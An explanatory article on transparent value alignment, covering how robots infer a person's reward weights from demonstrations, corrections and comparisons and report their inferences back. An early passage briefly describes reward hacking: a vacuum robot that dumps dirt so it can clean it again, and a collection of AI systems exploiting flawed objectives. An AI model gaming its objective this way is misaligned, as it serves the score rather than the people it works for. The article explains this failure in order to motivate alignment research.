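# Transparent value alignment: how robots infer human values and show people what they have inferred

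## What transparent value alignment proposes

Transparent value alignment (TVA) is an approach to human-robot interaction in which a robot infers what a person wants from a task, tells the person what it has inferred so far, and changes its estimate when the person corrects it. The name comes from *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman and Shah, 2023), a conference paper by Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three months later, Sanneman set the idea out at length in a doctoral thesis of the same title (Sanneman, 2023). TVA belongs to the field of value alignment, which tries to make the goals of autonomous systems match those of the people they work for. It adds ideas from explainable AI, the study of systems that can explain to their users what they are doing and why.

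### Why people cannot just list what they want

The approach starts from Sanneman's observation that people, including experts, often cannot list their objectives completely, accurately and in a form that a machine can plan with. For example, someone who asks a household robot to bring a mug of coffee to their desk may forget to mention the laptop. They may mention it but overstate how much it matters, so the robot takes a needlessly long route around the room. Or they may just say "be careful", which would be enough for a human helper but is not something a motion planner can use.

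A human helper would also fill in the gaps, but a planning algorithm searches for whatever behaviour scores best on its list, and it can sacrifice anything missing from that list without lowering its score. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns points for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. Such examples are common enough that *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which gathers anecdotes of AI systems exploiting flaws in their objectives, advises developers to distrust a new objective even after extensive testing. We can't infer from a collection of failures how often objectives fail, but most experienced developers apparently now expect loopholes.

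Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse the same worry mathematically. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* models a person who cares about several attributes of a world with limited resources, and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. The paper derives the exact conditions under which endlessly optimising that incomplete objective drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. Roughly, the machine takes resources from the attributes its objective omits. A robot carrying a mug stops when the mug arrives, so the damage at home is more limited, such as a wet laptop, but it also comes from an objective that omits something the person cares about.

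### States, policies and a linear reward

Researchers usually describe a task like the mug delivery as a Markov decision process. It has *states*, which are the possible situations (where the arm is, how far the mug leans, where the laptop sits), and *actions*, which are the moves the robot can make in each state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A *reward function* gives each state a score, and the robot looks for the policy that leads to the highest total score.

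Nearly all the work around TVA gives the reward function the same simple form:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Here φ(s) is a list of *features*, measurable aspects of the state s, and w is a list of *weights*, one number per feature, that set how much each feature raises or lowers the state's score. A trip's score is the sum of its states' scores. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates a coffee delivery with four features that matter: horizontal distance to the laptop, horizontal distance to the person, height above the table, and how upright the cup is. The table also holds an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker pen, but the features for these objects have true weights of zero.

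An example with made-up numbers shows what the weights do. Suppose the robot has two routes to the desk. The direct route takes 10 steps, 4 of them close to the laptop. The detour takes 16 steps and stays well clear of the laptop. The mug stays upright on both routes, so that feature doesn't affect the comparison. The robot loses one point per step for the time it takes.

| Route | Steps | Steps near laptop | Total if laptop weight is −3 | Total if laptop weight is −1 | Total if laptop is not on the list |
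|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 4 | −22 | −14 | −10 |
| Detour | 16 | 0 | −16 | −16 | −16 |

The robot takes the detour when the laptop has a weight of −3 and goes straight past it when the weight is −1. It switches routes at −1.5. Leaving the laptop off the list of features has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. In both right-hand columns, the robot takes the direct route although the person wanted the detour, in one case because the weight was too close to zero and in the other because the laptop was not on the list.

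Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) argue in *Value Alignment Verification* that representing what someone wants as a weighted sum of features is not very restrictive, because a feature can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the state. For example, "close to the laptop" could mean "close to the laptop while the mug is full and the lid is open". That seems right, but the difficulty then lies in choosing the features, which someone or something still has to supply even though the person no longer has to supply the weights. Engineers can write the features by hand, a system can learn them, or a language model can suggest them from a description of the task. In Merker and colleagues' setup, as in much of this work, the robot starts with a candidate list.

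### What "value" means in this literature

In this line of work a person's "values" are, in most cases, the weights of a reward function for one task. Brown and colleagues are explicit about it: they define values "in the reinforcement learning sense", and count a robot as exactly aligned with a person if the robot's policy is optimal under that person's reward function. (Reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns behaviour from rewards, also uses "value" for the total reward that a state can be expected to lead to. That is another thing again.)

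In ordinary usage, "values" has a much wider meaning. People tend to use the word for commitments such as honesty, loyalty, privacy or faith, which hold across tasks and which they could give reasons for. Some robotics research uses it in roughly the same way. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), for instance, reviews the values at stake when robots enter healthcare, education and private homes, where the ethical questions are about people's well-being and quality of life. By contrast, a weight of −3 on nearness to the laptop records how strongly a person wants the robot to keep away from it, but not the reason, which could be respect for other people's property, a deadline tonight or coffee spilled on a keyboard last week.

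The gap between the narrow and wide senses probably matters very little for fetching coffee. It matters more if someone confuses the two and concludes that a robot with the right weights has grasped what a person stands for. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief on the ethics of AI, notes that alignment work tends to treat preferences as concrete expressions of values, and that philosophers increasingly doubt this. Work on TVA can stay neutral in that dispute as long as it makes claims only about tasks.

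The robot's goal is to serve the person's reward function, and it gets better at this as it learns what that function is. It should not adopt the person's desires as its own, though the word "alignment" can suggest this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person whose behaviour reveals a desire for coffee. The robot should learn that the person wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself.

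### Once round the loop

Sanneman describes TVA as a process of two-way communication and inference. With the mug it might go like this.

At the start, the person knows what they want, though perhaps only well enough to say which of two trips they prefer. Brown and colleagues call such values implicit, and call values explicit only if their owner could write them down as a reward function. The robot starts with its list of features and a model of how its arm moves, but without the weights. Instead, it has a *belief* about them, which the person cannot see. A belief here means a probability assigned to each possible set of weights.

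The person then carries the mug to the desk a few times while the robot watches. The robot raises the probability of weights that would explain those trips and lowers the rest. This is inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward function from behaviour. After several trips, the robot is fairly sure how much weight to give keeping the mug upright, but much less sure about distance from the laptop, because some trips passed close to it and others did not. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes this situation. The person may be indifferent to the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the mug level to hold a steady distance, and the trips look the same either way.

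Next the robot reports its belief. It might display its estimated weights, act out the route it would take, or say that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, which is close to the wording Merker and colleagues give their robot. The report shows the person where the robot's estimate differs from what they want. They can respond by demonstrating a trip that stays well away from the laptop, choosing between two proposed routes, or correcting the robot in words. The robot then updates its belief and reports again.

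The loop stops when the person finds nothing in the report to change. The two sets of weights may still differ, because the person may have misread the report or the report may have left something out. If the robot's list of features doesn't include the laptop, an accurate report could reveal the omission, but a correction helps only if the robot can add features as well as reweigh the ones it has.

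### Why the loop needs both halves

In transparent value alignment (TVA), a robot infers a person's values and shows the person what it has inferred. The word "transparent" refers to the second step, since earlier methods already inferred values but did not report them. Inference is still needed, because without it the person would have to write out the numbers by hand again and would use the display only to check them.

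*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), which predates the name TVA, argues for having robots report what they have inferred, on the grounds that people will teach a robot faster and better if they can see the gaps in its understanding of their reward function. Without that information, they may keep demonstrating something the robot has already learned, such as how to hold a mug upright.

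Theory also supports this. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a game in which a person and a robot are both rewarded according to the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the two can play optimally using only the current state and the robot's belief about the reward function, so the person's best move depends on what the robot believes. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) develop a version of the game with more realistic people. They acknowledge that the person cannot observe the robot's belief directly, but assume that the person can compute it or infer it from the robot's behaviour, and treat any errors as noise. TVA replaces that assumption by having the robot tell the person what it believes.

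Watching a robot make a delivery is sometimes enough to show what it has learned, but not always. Suppose a chair blocks the direct route. The robot takes a detour, and the person concludes that it has learned about the laptop and stops teaching. When somebody moves the chair the next day, the robot may take the direct route. Behaviour can mislead the person about the robot for much the same reason that it can mislead the robot about the person, because several different sets of weights would have produced the same trip.

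This means there are two gaps to close. The first is between what the person wants and what the robot believes they want, and teaching the robot closes it. The second is between what the robot believes and what the person thinks it believes, and the robot closes it by reporting what it has inferred. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022) make a similar point in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, where they say a robot teammate has to be both a good listener, who infers what its users intend, and an expressive speaker, who can explain its decisions. A robot that fails in either role can leave the team misaligned.

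Correction also matters because, in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, letting the person update the incomplete objective over time can lead to better outcomes. The person doesn't need to get the objective right at the outset if they can keep correcting it, but to correct it they have to know what it currently contains.

However, a person who receives too much information may take in only part of it, or none, as Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) warn in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. One sentence can describe a mug delivery with four features but not a reward function with forty, and a complete and accurate account of the larger function might not improve the person's understanding. The TVA framework does not specify what form the report should take.

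### The intended settings

Sanneman discusses case studies in three areas where TVA could be used in the future: industrial robotics, planning Mars rover operations, and search and rescue. The evidence that TVA is needed is stronger for some of these areas than for others.

Demand for the teaching half of TVA is best documented in factories. For *The State of Industrial Robotics*, Sanneman, Fourie and Shah (2020) held nine interviews with robot makers, applied research institutes and large manufacturers in Germany, France and Italy. Most of the companies stressed that robots should be easier to use and program. Many hoped that line workers, who know the process best, would eventually reprogram robots themselves without knowing much about software. Several spoke of "programming the task instead of the robot", by which they meant anything from graphical programming languages to workers showing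 the robot what to do. One manufacturer said smaller firms would gain the most, because they make a greater variety of products and have fewer engineers. There was less demand for the other half of TVA, in which robots show people what they have inferred. Explainable AI came up in only one of the nine interviews, and none of the interviews were with line workers, who would be reading the robot's reports.

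For Mars, Sanneman drew on observations of the daily planning for the Curiosity rover at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021), a study of Mars surface operations, describes a large team whose members have separate and overlapping objectives, and who must understand one another's aims and agree on a plan within a fixed time. It also looks ahead to more autonomous spacecraft, to which the team would have to convey its intent as well as its commands. According to *Trusted AI on Mars*, an onboard planner took control of another rover, Perseverance, in October 2023, and the rover now revises its own schedule about 16 times a day instead of following a rigid set of instructions from operators. When energy runs short, the planner has to trade one request against another, which is the kind of choice that weights describe. Deciding whose weights to use is harder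 than in the mug example, which involved only one person, because a rover serves a team of scientists and engineers with competing demands on the same battery.

Sanneman treats search and rescue as a case of people and autonomous systems planning a mission together. A coordinator might want robots to cover ground quickly at first and search more thoroughly once there are signs of survivors, but might never have stated that trade-off. It would be useful for the robots to infer it, but a mistaken inference could do great harm, so the coordinator has good reason to check what they have inferred. However, the coordinator would have very little time to read an explanation.

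## How a robot infers values from human actions

In the mug example, the robot raised the probability of weights that would explain the person's trips. To do that, a robot needs a model of how people choose, to work out how likely an action would have been under each candidate reward function. It can then update its belief and make a new plan.

### One push, worked through

Suppose a robot arm can carry a cup to a desk along two paths. The short path goes over a laptop and has length 1 and exposure 1, where exposure is the time the cup spends above the laptop. The long path goes around the laptop and has length 2 and exposure 0. The reward is minus the weighted sum of these two features, so a larger weight means the person minds that feature more.

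To keep the arithmetic short, the robot considers only two hypotheses about the person's weights. Hypothesis A is (1, 0), for someone who wants the cup quickly and doesn't care about the laptop. Hypothesis B is (1, 3), for someone who would accept up to three extra units of length to keep the cup away from the laptop. The robot has no reason to prefer either, so it gives each a probability of 0.50.

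It also needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the *noisily rational* model, or Boltzmann rationality, in which people pick better options more often but not always. The probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β · reward):

P(choice) = exp(β · reward of that choice) / sum of exp(β · reward) over all the options

The number β measures how reliable the person's choices are. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they pick the best option nearly every time.

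Now the arm sets off along the short path, and the person pushes it onto the long one. With β = 1, the numbers are:

| Hypothesis | Reward of short path | Reward of long path | Probability of choosing the long path | Belief before the push | Belief after the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: weights (1, 0) | −1 | −2 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| B: weights (1, 3) | −4 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's earlier probability by the probability it gave to the observed choice, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

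P(B | push) = (0.88 × 0.50) / (0.88 × 0.50 + 0.27 × 0.50) ≈ 0.77

One push leaves some doubt, because a person who fits A but chooses imperfectly would still choose the long path about a quarter of the time. A second push of the same kind would raise the probability of B to 0.91.

How much the robot learns depends heavily on β. With β = 5, the same single push raises B from 0.50 to 0.99; with β = 0.1, it raises B only to 0.54. A robot that overestimates how reliable people are can therefore become nearly certain of something after one clumsy push.

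The robot then has to plan with its new belief. One simple approach is to choose the path with the best average reward across the two hypotheses. After the push, the short path averages −3.30 and the long path −2, so the arm goes round. A robot using this rule would also have gone round at even odds (−2.5 against −2), so the arm in the example must have started with another rule, such as taking the shortest path until someone objects. The push does change the averaging robot's route on another desk, where the way round has length 3. There it takes the short path at even odds (−2.5 against −3) but goes round after the push (−3.30 against −3). Nobody has corrected the robot on that desk, so it couldn't have changed its route there if it had only memorised the push.

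### Why the formula is exponential

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive the noisily rational model from Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. If a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by an average of ε, many patterns of choice are possible. They choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out pattern with that average, because any other would assume something more about the person. This gives the exponential formula, with exactly one β for each ε. A shortfall of zero gives an infinite β, and a person who systematically chose badly would have a negative β.

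This is a good reason to use the formula when the robot knows nothing else about how a person makes mistakes, but it isn't evidence that people make mistakes this way. Real errors often have patterns that the formula leaves out.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

The cup example infers values from one choice between two paths. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) makes the same kind of inference for whole tasks, usually from demonstrations. In behaviour cloning, by contrast, a robot copies what an expert does. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of an expert turning right at a particular intersection. A robot that clones this behaviour learns to turn right there. An IRL robot looks for features of the trip that would explain the turn, perhaps a faster road, and can use them at intersections where it has never seen anyone drive.

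In one of the earliest papers on the problem, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and worked out every reward function that would make it so. There are many, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviours are equally good. To choose among them, Ng and Russell suggested favouring the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives most clearly, which linear programming can find efficiently.

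Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a robot can often perform about as well as an expert without recovering the expert's reward function. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance driven on each kind of road. Two drivers with the same feature totals then get the same score, whatever the weights are, so a robot that matches the expert's totals will do about as well by the expert's own standard. This is enough if the robot only has to do the task, but it is less helpful if the robot also has to tell the person what it thinks they want.

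Many distributions over paths can match the demonstrated feature totals. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) chooses the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread-out. Each path then has a probability proportional to exp(θ·f), where f is the path's feature totals and θ the weights. This is the noisily rational model again, with whole paths as the options and β absorbed into the weights.

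To find the weights, the algorithm starts with a guess and computes the feature totals that a noisily rational person with those weights would produce. It then compares these with the totals in the demonstrations. If the drivers made fewer left turns than the guess predicts, the algorithm increases the penalty on left turns, and it keeps adjusting the weights until the totals match. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, most IRL algorithms run a similar loop of two linked steps.

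Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They collected GPS traces from 25 drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The model used 22 features, including miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The fastest route shared 72.4%, and the route predicted by a version that applied the exponential formula to each turn separately shared 77.3%. The improvements were statistically significant, but driving time alone accounts for most of the model's accuracy.

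The turn-by-turn version also has a flaw in that it can give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose there are three equally good routes, and two of them share their first turn. The whole-path model gives each route a probability of one third. The turn-by-turn model gives 50% to the route that branches off alone and 25% to each of the others, and these probabilities can change for the trip back.

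Later researchers replaced the weighted sum with neural networks. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) traces this work from apprenticeship learning to neural methods such as Guided Cost Learning, and contrasts it with newer models that score a task's progress directly from observations such as images. Such a score could show whether the cup has reached the desk, but it isn't meant to explain anyone's behaviour.

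### Many kinds of feedback as choices from a set

People reveal what they want in many ways besides demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues show that the noisily rational formula can model many of them if the robot knows the *choice set*, which is everything the person could have done instead, and can translate each option into robot behaviour. The robot needs this translation because a reward function can score a path but can't directly score human actions such as a shove or a sentence.

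| Feedback | What the person chose from | What the options mean as robot behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path they could have shown | The path itself |
| Physical correction | Every push they could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Comparison | The two paths on offer | The path itself |
| Stop command | Pressing stop, or doing nothing | Staying put from that moment on, or finishing the planned path |
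| State of a room | Every state the room could have been in | The past behaviour that could have led to that state |
| Spoken instruction | Every instruction they might have given | All the paths that fit the words |
| Praise or punishment | Praise, or punishment | The path the robot took, or the path the person had expected |

In a comparison, the person sees both options, so the choice set is known. With most other kinds of feedback, the robot has to assume which options the person was choosing from. Not having to list the options is an advantage, because a person can search through the possible paths for one to demonstrate, even though nobody could list them all. But if the robot assumes the wrong set, it will draw the wrong conclusion from the choice.

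The push in the cup example was a simplified correction with only two options. If the robot had shown the person both paths and asked which was better, and the person had chosen the long one, the robot would have formed the same belief.

Now suppose that, instead of pushing the arm, the person presses stop when it is halfway along the short path and hasn't yet reached the laptop. Suppose also that delivering the cup is worth 3 points, which doesn't change the evidence from the push because the cup arrives on both paths. Stopping gives a reward of −0.5 under either hypothesis, while carrying on would have given 2 under A and −1 under B. The person would press stop about 8% of the time under A and about 62% of the time under B, so the robot's belief in B rises from 0.50 to 0.89. With these numbers, stopping is stronger evidence than pushing, because the person gave up the delivery to do it.

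A robot can also interpret language better by considering what else the person might have said. For example, a robot could obey the instruction "Do not go into the water" by never moving, but it can rule out that reading because someone who wanted a motionless robot would have asked for one. For praise and punishment, Jeon and colleagues draw on studies showing that people judge a robot against their expectations. A punishment therefore means that the robot did worse than the person expected, and the robot shouldn't treat it as a fixed penalty.

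### What a room reveals about the people in it

The state of a room is the least obvious kind of feedback, since nobody needs to be there when the robot observes it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves. If an unbroken vase stands in the middle of a room that someone has been walking through, that person has probably taken care not to knock it over.

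Their algorithm simulates the past. For each candidate set of weights, it considers every sequence of actions that could have ended in the room's present state, and adds up how likely a noisily rational person with those weights would have been to produce each one:

P(state | weights) = sum over possible pasts of P(past | weights)

Shah and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. In one, the robot was told only to reach a purple door, and it walked round the vase on the way. In another, it had no instructions, but a basket near some apple trees held two apples, and the robot began to harvest apples. In a third, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was gone. The robot inferred that the person wanted the train to keep running, and delivered the other battery. The researchers compared their method with one that penalises any change to the room. The second method also protected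 the vase, but it didn't harvest any apples, and it let the train run down when nobody had told the robot to keep it going.

When the vase was somewhere the person would never have walked, the robot broke it, because an intact vase is no evidence of care if nobody has been near it. The robot did better when it didn't know where the person had started. It then had to consider routes that would have hit the vase, and it went round. The inference also depends on how long the robot thinks the person has been there. Picking two apples in a few steps suggests that someone likes apples, but picking only two in a hundred steps suggests that they don't much care.

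These experiments gave the robot hand-coded features and a perfect model of how its world works, which Shah and colleagues call unrealistic assumptions. A real kitchen would be much harder, partly because many of the things in it got where they are by accident.

### Learning from when people step in

People also choose when to correct a robot. A person who lets the arm travel halfway before pushing it has tolerated the first half, and a method that uses only the push ignores this information. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses what happened both before and after the intervention.

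One method turns each correction into a set of comparisons between moments. After the person steps in, it compares the corrected motion with the robot's planned motion at 30 matching points and assumes that the person preferred the corrected one each time. Before the person steps in, it assumes that each moment was worse than the one before. A small neural network then learns to score moments to match these comparisons. The method assumes only that the correction is better than what it replaced, which is a weaker assumption than treating it as a demonstration of ideal behaviour.

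Wang and Fitzgerald used 876 corrections from 120 people who had supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. Nobody can observe a person's reward function directly, so they used two substitute tests, which were to infer where the arm was supposed to go and to predict how soon the person would step in.

Comparisons from after the intervention were better for inferring the goal, but those from before it better predicted the timing. In the runs that the researchers used to choose their settings, the error in the inferred goal was 0.07 with the later comparisons and 0.16 with the earlier ones, on a scale where zero is a perfect match. The predicted time of the correction was off by an average of 0.94 seconds with the earlier comparisons and 1.18 seconds with the later ones. A plain weighted sum of the same features was far worse than the neural network at inferring the goal, with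 an error of 1.57 on the later comparisons. The many other methods that rely on weighted sums may have the same problem, although these features described the arm's motion and different features might have worked better.

A combined model, which keeps one score for each period, did well on both tests. It clearly beat a version of an earlier method, MILE, that also learns from both the timing and the content of corrections. It wasn't significantly better than the best single source on either test, but its advantage is that one model can do both jobs. It was also accurate on people whose corrections it had never seen, which suggests that different people's corrections have much in common. However, no robot has yet used these scores to decide what to do. The timing test also gave the model the true goal, which a robot in someone's home would have to infer.

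### What combining feedback gains

In principle, combining different kinds of feedback is easy. If each piece of feedback depends only on the person's reward function and not on the other pieces, the robot can multiply their probabilities and apply Bayes' rule as before. Jeon and colleagues tested the benefit of combining feedback in simulated grid worlds with three features, where the robot could ask for ten pieces of feedback. The robot learned a lot from the first demonstrations but little from later ones. It learned more slowly from comparisons but ended up with a more precise estimate of the reward. When it could ask for either, it started with demonstrations and then used comparisons to settle the details, which gave it the benefits of both.

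Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, explain why this order works. They assume a teacher who never makes mistakes, so each piece of feedback rules out some sets of weights completely. A demonstration rules out many at once, because the path shown must be at least as good as every other path from the same starting point. A comparison rules out fewer, but it can rank any two paths, including two bad ones that no competent teacher would demonstrate. In one small grid world, demonstrations left the least ambiguity for every amount of feedback from 1 to 20 pieces, with comparisons catching up only from about 15. The paper proves that with unlimited feedback, comparisons leave less ambiguity than demonstrations, corrections or stop commands, except in degenerate cases where two kinds of feedback impose the same constraints.

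The same paper finds that the teaching environment also matters. A robot can't learn about laptops in a room without one, however much feedback the person gives. Larian and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm that first picks a few informative environments and then picks the feedback to give in each. They generated 50 versions of each of two simulated worlds, one with lava, and kept 10 of each for testing. They measured *regret*, the reward a robot loses by planning with the inferred weights instead of the true ones. With any single kind of feedback, regret on the test environments was zero in the world without lava and close to zero in the lava world. Pairing demonstrations with another kind of feedback also brought regret to nearly zero in both worlds, while a teacher who spread the same amount of feedback at random did worse.

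Most of this gain seems to come from choosing the environments well. Mixing in another kind of feedback can't improve on one that already brings regret to zero, and it probably helps most when the available feedback is weak. In the lava world, for example, the algorithm needed an average of 12 environments to teach with stop commands and 5.5 to teach with demonstrations. Still, when the teacher gave feedback at random, stop commands beat comparisons there, because the stops tended to come just before the robot entered the lava, while two randomly chosen paths rarely differed in whether they touched it. All of this was in simulation with a perfect teacher, and Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work.

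When a robot accepts several kinds of feedback, a person's choice of which kind to give is also evidence about their values. If someone presses stop when they could have nudged the arm, that suggests no small adjustment would have been good enough. Jeon and colleagues call this choice a *meta-choice* and model it with the same formula, using the kinds of feedback as the options. A robot that only multiplies the separate probabilities together would miss this evidence.

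## Why the same actions fit many different values

Unlike the robot in the cup example, a real robot has more than two hypotheses to weigh and doesn't know how the person makes choices. Many reward functions would lead a perfectly rational person to act the same way, and if the robot doesn't know how rational the person is, the same actions fit even opposite values. The robot can get an answer by assuming a model of how people choose, but if that model is wrong, the robot may become confident in the wrong values.

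### If the person makes no mistakes

A reward function is *identifiable* from some kind of evidence if an unlimited amount of that evidence would single it out. Behaviour generally can't do this, even if the person always acts optimally. A constant reward, such as Ng and Russell's all-zero reward, fits anything the person does. Doubling every weight also leaves the best route unchanged, so the person would make the same decisions.

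*Potential shaping* is a less obvious change that makes no difference. It takes any function Φ that gives each state a number, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward still counts if it arrives one step later. If Φ is zero wherever the task ends, the added terms cancel over a whole trip, and only the first one remains:

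Σ γᵗ(γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = −Φ(s₀)

Every trip from the same starting point therefore gains or loses the same amount. For example, suppose Φ is minus the number of steps left to the desk, and there is no discounting. The robot then earns a point for each step towards the desk and loses one for each step away. If the desk is ten steps away, every completed trip earns ten extra points, whatever the route. Someone who enjoys seeing the cup get closer and someone who only wants it delivered would choose the same routes.

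Perfect behaviour also shows little about how strongly a person feels. If the weight on length is 1, a person who never makes mistakes carries the cup round the laptop whenever the laptop's weight is above 1, so the robot can't tell a weight of 1.1 from a weight of 100. A noisily rational person reveals more. If they go round on 88% of trips and the robot knows that β is 1, the laptop's weight must be 3, because a weight of 2 would give 73% and a weight of 4 would give 95%.

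In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which changes to a reward function each kind of evidence could never reveal. Unlimited demonstrations from a noisily rational person with a known β leave only two such changes undetectable in the situations they cover: potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. Similarly, noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones, because the rate at which people pick the worse option shows how close the two options are. However, this only works if people's mistakes follow the formula and the robot sees enough of them to measure the rate.

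### When the ambiguity matters

A robot doesn't always need to know which reward function is right. If all the candidates lead to the same best route, it can use any of them. Under a test from Skalse and colleagues, evidence is sufficient for an intended use if all the reward functions that fit it would give the same result in that use. Most kinds of evidence pass if the robot only needs to find the best behaviour in the environment where it was taught. Even error-free comparisons can fail when chance is involved. Someone may rank a quick delivery above a slow one and a slow one above a spill, but the ranking doesn't show whether they would accept a 5% risk of a spill to get the cup sooner.

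Moving the robot to a new environment is much riskier. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a slippery grid, where a robot that tries to move up is equally likely to land straight ahead, ahead and to the left, or ahead and to the right. One reward function gives 0 points for all three outcomes, and another gives 20 for landing straight ahead and −10 for landing on either side. Both average 0 points, so no one could tell them apart by watching behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where the robot always lands straight ahead, moving up is worth 0 points under the first and 20 under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that even if the two environments differ only slightly, the learned reward function can be as far from the true one as their measure of distance allows.

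This result requires a reward function that can score the state an action leads to. Most work on TVA uses weighted sums of features that score only the current state, so the result does not apply to it. A short list of features therefore removes much of the ambiguity, provided they are the right features.

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of evidence reduces the ambiguity if each can rule out possibilities that the other can't. In a single environment, though, most kinds of evidence seem to leave similar possibilities open, so Skalse and colleagues suggest using several environments, as Larian and colleagues later did.

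### If the robot doesn't know how rational the person is

So far, we have assumed that the robot knows how the person turns wishes into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*, the process, including any biases, that turns the reward function into behaviour. They show that even if the robot knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, it can't rule out any reward function, because for each one there is a planner that would produce the same behaviour. The simplest such planner ignores the reward function and produces the person's behaviour directly.

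Here are three explanations of a person who takes the cup round the laptop on 88% of trips:

| What the person wants | How they choose | Chance of the long path | Better path for this person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short trip that avoids the laptop: weights (1, 3) | Usually well: β = 1 | 0.88 | Long |
| A long trip over the laptop: weights (−1, −3) | Usually badly: β = −1 | 0.88 | Short |
| Nothing in particular: weights (0, 0) | From habit, whatever the reward | 0.88 | Either |

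The noisily rational formula multiplies β by the reward, so the two minus signs cancel, and the sensible person and the contrary one make the same choices at this desk and every other. If the robot starts out considering the two explanations equally likely, it will still do so after a thousand pushes. If it then looks for the path with the best average reward, every path will average zero.

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how badly the robot could do because of this ignorance. Whatever the robot does, some reward function consistent with everything it has seen would make it lose at least half as much as it possibly could.

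Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help the robot, although most people would suggest it as a way to rule out the absurd contrary person. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates both the planner and the reward function. Any explanation that fits has to generate the person's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a bare description of that behaviour. The habit explanation is hardly longer than this description. The same is true of the explanation that the person, at every moment, wants only to do exactly what they are doing. Turning the sensible person into the contrary one takes only two minus signs, so those two explanations are about equally simple.

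A realistic explanation would probably be longer than any of these, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. For example, seeing an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would need to include such details for each person. If the true explanation is longer, a robot that prefers short ones would tend to reject it.

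The claim that the true explanation is longer is the least certain part of the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments, and the length of a program also depends on the programming language. The claim that simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite depends only on the language being able to express a minus sign briefly.

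Merker and colleagues' robot faces a milder version of this problem. It can't tell whether the person is indifferent to the laptop, which would be part of their reward function, or distracted, which would be part of their planner.

### Ways round the problem

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree. So people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. One example is requiring β to be positive, which rules out the contrary person in the table. This only means that people are more likely to choose what they want than what they don't, which is easy to accept for someone carrying coffee. It is less useful for someone who keeps missing deadlines, who may not care about them or may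 just plan badly.

The robot could also ask people what they want. Answers are a kind of behaviour, so the formal argument applies to them too. A person who secretly wanted the cup over the laptop, and always said otherwise, would give the same answers as a person who didn't. Still, it seems safer to assume that people usually mean what they say about a cup of coffee than to assume a complete theory of how they plan. But people's answers aren't always stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their values differently depending on the order of the questions. In another study, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side.

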